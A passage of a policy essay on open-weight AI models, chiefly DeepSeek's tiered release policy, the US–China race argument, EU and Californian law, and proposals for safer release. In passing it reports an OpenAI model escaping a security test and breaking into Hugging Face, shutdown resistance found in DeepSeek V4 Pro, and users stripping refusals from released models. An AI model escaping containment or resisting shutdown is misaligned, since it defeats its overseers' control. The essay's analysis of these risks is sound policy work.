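Chinese state media questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, described the May paper as an attempt to protect the company's commercial interests. *China Daily* called the September proposal a move "to blunt China's AI advance", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026). Outside China, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*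 similarly argues that American AI companies promoted the idea of a race because it served them.

Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so its motives deserve scrutiny. But a slowdown would also cost Anthropic money, and questioning its motives does not refute the claim that close competition discourages testing. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described similar pressure in a personal blog post that Zhang translates. Liu wrote that other companies would develop their models even if he held back, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Zhang also finds that Chinese technologists increasingly attribute American warnings to anti-Chinese ideology, which will make it harder for governments to coordinate as Amodei hopes.

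Events in the autumn of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both decisions came after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had brought open models closer to the frontier. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

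These delays were short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The companies also announced these decisions, whereas a laboratory that shortens its tests under pressure has little reason to disclose it. The autumn's events therefore show that companies can still stop for safety reasons when Chinese models are close behind, but not how often competition leads them to do less for safety.

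People also disagree about how much caution would reduce the American lead over China. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If that is roughly right, fear of China is a poor reason to skip tests. However, a long slowdown by American companies alone could use up much of a lead of four to nine months.

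### The case for access

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company releases its models openly because keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and openness helps a company attract people. Liu gives a more political reason. He fears that a few technology companies will control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with weak systems. He wants the best AI "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way", and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that. This is his personal view, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed it nor asked him to withdraw it.

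Chinese models are cheap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on the same index of general ability. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software, which Beijing offsets with subsidies. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that this state support may not last and that the developers' business models are unproven. Developers outside China use these models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, however, and Anthropic says that large businesses still use closed models more.

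Open weights also give users control. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer and adapt it to a particular task. The developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy, which protects people who depend on the model but also prevents the recall of a dangerous one. Losing access became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Wang and Zhang (2026) recount in a *China Daily* opinion article, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, that Anthropic could not reliably check who its users were, so it temporarily took both models offline worldwide.

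Users who adopt Chinese open-weight models to rely less on American firms may come to rely partly on Chinese ones instead. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the spread of these models to change who depends on whom for technology. Users can keep the version they have downloaded, but they still depend on DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish a better one.

Releasing the weights also helps researchers, who can then test a model without its provider's filters, repeat someone else's experiment on the same version and study the model's internal calculations. AISI says that some of its safety research requires such access. With a closed model, outsiders can do this work only if the developer cooperates. Much of the evidence about weak safeguards in Chinese models exists because the developers released the weights.

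Network defenders sometimes need a model that will handle malicious material. When an OpenAI model escaped a security test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models. Hall reports that those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

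After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for access in computer security, where defenders can analyse an attack and ship a fix within weeks, but it is little evidence against his concern about biology.

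### Limits on access

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers can examine how a model behaves but cannot fully check what it learned from, whether that data included benchmark questions, or where a particular bias came from. They also cannot rebuild the model from scratch to see which stage of training weakened its safeguards.

The strongest models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A university or a mid-sized company may be able to run K3, but most individuals will have to use a copy on someone else's servers. They may still pay less and can choose among hosts, but the host can see their data, add guardrails or withdraw the service. Smaller models, such as the smallest Qwen3 versions,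 can run on a laptop but are much less capable.

Hardware costs are a weaker barrier to misuse than to private use by a hospital or school. An attacker can rent computing power for a short time, and Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 shows that $1,000 may be enough for a serious attack. A hospital or school that wants a private model has to pay all year for the machines and for people to maintain them.

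## Which safeguards and disclosure rules should apply to open weights?

Much of the dispute is about which models developers should release, what tests they should run first, and what they should tell the public. DeepSeek set out its position on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page summary of an internal risk policy. According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an earlier essay on the forum LessWrong, no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy when the essay was written, and DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model with no documented safety testing.

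### How DeepSeek's policy works

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself or seeks power. For each risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

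DeepSeek distinguishes a model's abilities from its tendencies, such as being able to deceive people from being inclined to do so, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction is more useful for a hosted model than for open weights, because further training can change a downloaded model's tendencies.

DeepSeek approves hosting and open weights separately, so a model can be approved for its website but not for download. Testers must switch off the provider's filters on every candidate for open release and run the model as a downloader would. This matters because R1's results were much worse without filters. But these tests leave the model's built-in safeguards in place. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were stricter in this respect because they included versions trained for harmful tasks.

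DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each domain, regardless of its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. The scores in this table are invented for a hypothetical domain in which the strongest open model solves 40 of 100 test tasks and the best closed model solves 75.

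| Tier | Ability in the domain | Example score | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | 0–39 | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | 40–74 | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
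| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | 75–100 | No release unless red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally. The committee must also approve |

A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and the analysis estimates how far a model is from it. DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The framework's first version, from 2025, also had yellow lines, which served as early warnings. A model below the yellow lines could be used routinely, one that crossed a yellow line needed stronger protections and controlled deployment, and one that crossed a red line called for a halt. The framework is voluntary and binds only companies that adopt it.

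The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

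DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release. As 程 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the card or an accompanying technical report must describe the training data, the licence and the model's known limitations. It must also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the domains covered, summarise the test results (including any from outsiders) and give the reasons for release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, it will publish safety results with the weights, rather than months later as it did for R1.

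### A model in two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 30 in biology and 50 in hacking on the invented scale, which makes it L1 in biology and L2 in hacking. Assume it is also L1 in manipulation and loss of control.

DeepSeek might put this model on its website first, with filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Releasing the weights is harder because the same weights contain both the biology knowledge and the hacking skill. The company cannot publish one without the other, so the stricter tier applies. Testers run the model without filters in all four domains. Other staff estimate how far its hacking risk is from the red line and try to reduce that risk, preferably with measures that still work after a download, before the committee decides whether to release the weights.

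If the committee refuses the release, DeepSeek can keep the model on its own servers or weaken its hacking ability and try again. If the committee approves it, the company might give the weights to a few network defenders first, and it would have to explain in the model card why it considered the release acceptable.

### Weak points in the policy

Now suppose that, the day before the committee meets, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 55 in hacking. DeepSeek's model still scores 50 and would help an attacker as much as before, but it is now L1, so it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Every stronger open release raises the L1 ceiling in this way. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models on the same grounds, calling it "a moving target".

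The problem would probably have affected V4 Pro. In Concordia AI's results, the August version ranked below the best open-weight model in every dangerous area, which suggests it would be L1 in all of them despite its weak safeguards. R1 might have faced closer review because it was among the strongest open-weight models in January 2025 and may have reached L2 in some domain. DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability results that could show whether it had.

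A reasonable case for relative tiers is that they direct reviewers' time to the releases with the most marginal risk. DeepSeek also partly addresses the moving ceiling. 程 reports that for each hazard it records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Reviewers could then notice when many small steps had added up to a serious risk. Red lines stay fixed whatever rivals release, and DeepSeek says it will stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

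But red-line analysis begins only at L2. If a rival's release moves a model down to L1, the ordinary risk estimate would be the only check on releasing it. DeepSeek could close this gap by running a red-line analysis, even a short one, before every open release.

The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so two reviewers could interpret the same results differently. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses, and without them outsiders could not tell whether a margin is wide or thin. Both choices are partly justified, because nobody has a well-tested numerical limit for something like harmful manipulation, and a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a weapon might help an attacker. An outside reviewer could still check the analyses in confidence and publish a verdict.

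ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's evaluation teams are organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. That should help, but the committee above them is mostly company staff. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy also has no track record yet.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law leaves most of these decisions to developers. Regulations from 2023 on generative AI services apply to open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Developers also help write the more technical rules. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud among the organisations that drafted a Chinese safety standard for generative AI.

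China's main official guidance on wider risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Version 2.0, from September 2025, had already responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

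Under Version 3.0, companies should match their precautions to the level of risk and build safety into every stage from design to retirement. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, says in the same report that there is still a lack of regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

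The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, called the framework's first version non-binding guidance. Version 3.0 comes from the same committee and probably has the same status. SemiAnalysis claims that no Chinese rule requires developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations. The 2023 regulations and the framework are consistent with that claim, although a company that expects a regulator's spot check may test anyway.

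Beijing could change this quickly. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government has embraced open models without deciding how to balance openness and control. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, then for stronger risk awareness and secure, controllable AI. Many observers noticed only the first part, but Webster reads the two together as a version of Xi's long-standing position that development and security depend on each other.

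Webster reasons that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases earn China goodwill, attract investors and staff to its start-ups, and put pressure on expensive American competitors. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end them.

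In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026), Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen that China may eventually decide some models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. ChinaTalk imagines three outcomes for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos: a release with little interference, access for ministries and trusted companies before a limited public launch, or complete secrecy. Only the first clearly fits DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. The policy may therefore be partly meant to show Beijing that a company can manage the risk without a ban, though DeepSeek has not said so.

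### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It excuses developers of openly licensed models from some technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

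A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users because open weights are hard to monitor once released.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Developers of models above it must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. California requires developers to publish more than the EU does, but it lets them choose most of the tests. The EU requires testing and lets developers give much of the detail to regulators in private. Neither law exempts open-weight models above its threshold.

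Neither law exempts Chinese companies, but the thresholds may leave out many of their models. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply a model's active parameters by its training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. R1 added further training to V3, but probably not enough to reach either threshold.

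So neither law would automatically have required a dangerous-capability evaluation of R1, even if both had been in force in January 2025. The European Commission can, however, classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed the European threshold anyway. Enforcement would also be difficult. California, for instance, would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no presence there.

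### Proposals for release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on demonstrated safety. Their tiers resemble DeepSeek's but would follow shared standards, which government AI safety institutes would develop with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model meets the standard. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could share the weights only with verified researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share their data, or let people experiment with the model in a closed environment without access to the weights.

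Such a standard would have required DeepSeek to measure R1's dangerous capabilities before release. R1 might well have passed, since a model with poor refusals can still be too weak to add much danger. V4 Pro is a harder case because it could help untrained people with some biology tasks, and a strict standard might have limited it to verified users. That limit would exclude many of the students and small companies that benefit most from open weights, and one leak would defeat it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that capability gains may eventually make some models unsafe at any tier of openness, leaving most of the world without access to them.

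Staged release gives up less openness because the weights still come out in the end, unless something serious turns up. A developer first hosts the model, then gives the weights to selected testers before publishing them. DeepSeek would have had to hold back R1's weights for eight months to publish its detailed safety results first, which is a long time in this field. A delay of about three months would have let Concordia finish assessing the August version of V4 Pro before the public could download it. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company only has to consider staging, and only from L2 upward, so the policy might not have applied to V4 Pro. A delay helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the results are bad.

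A third proposal is to require outside testing before release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the United States could make market access for all AI models, including Chinese open-weight ones, depend on tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. Testing V4 Pro this way would have given DeepSeek the findings on shutdown resistance and jailbreaks while it could still act on them. Testing R1 would have produced a dangerous-capability evaluation.

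Testing takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than university groups. It also gives testers power over foreign competitors, and Chinese developers might distrust an American gatekeeper given the political framing of CAISI's 2025 comparison. Accrediting several testers, including Chinese ones, would reduce that problem. A rule on market access would mostly affect legitimate businesses and hosting companies, since criminals can download the weights elsewhere. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that an outright ban on Chinese open weights would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. A testing requirement would harm these firms much less than a ban, as long as models can pass the test and testers publish their criteria and work quickly.

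The remaining proposal is to build safeguards that survive modification, which current ones seldom do. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared after its release, and Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it. Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove through retraining, or use "unlearning" to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Critics object that these methods damage useful abilities or that attackers can get around them.

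Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted extensive retraining on such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. DeepSeek's policy includes filtering training data, but this general promise does not show how much dangerous biology the filtering removes.

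Thorough filtering might have reduced the biology help that V4 Pro could give to untrained people, and would have made R1's weak refusals matter less in biology. It would do less to prevent hacking, because the skills needed to find and exploit a software flaw overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Anyone could still download and modify a filtered model. Biologists with legitimate uses for the missing knowledge would lose the most, because they would need a specialised model or controlled access to get it.
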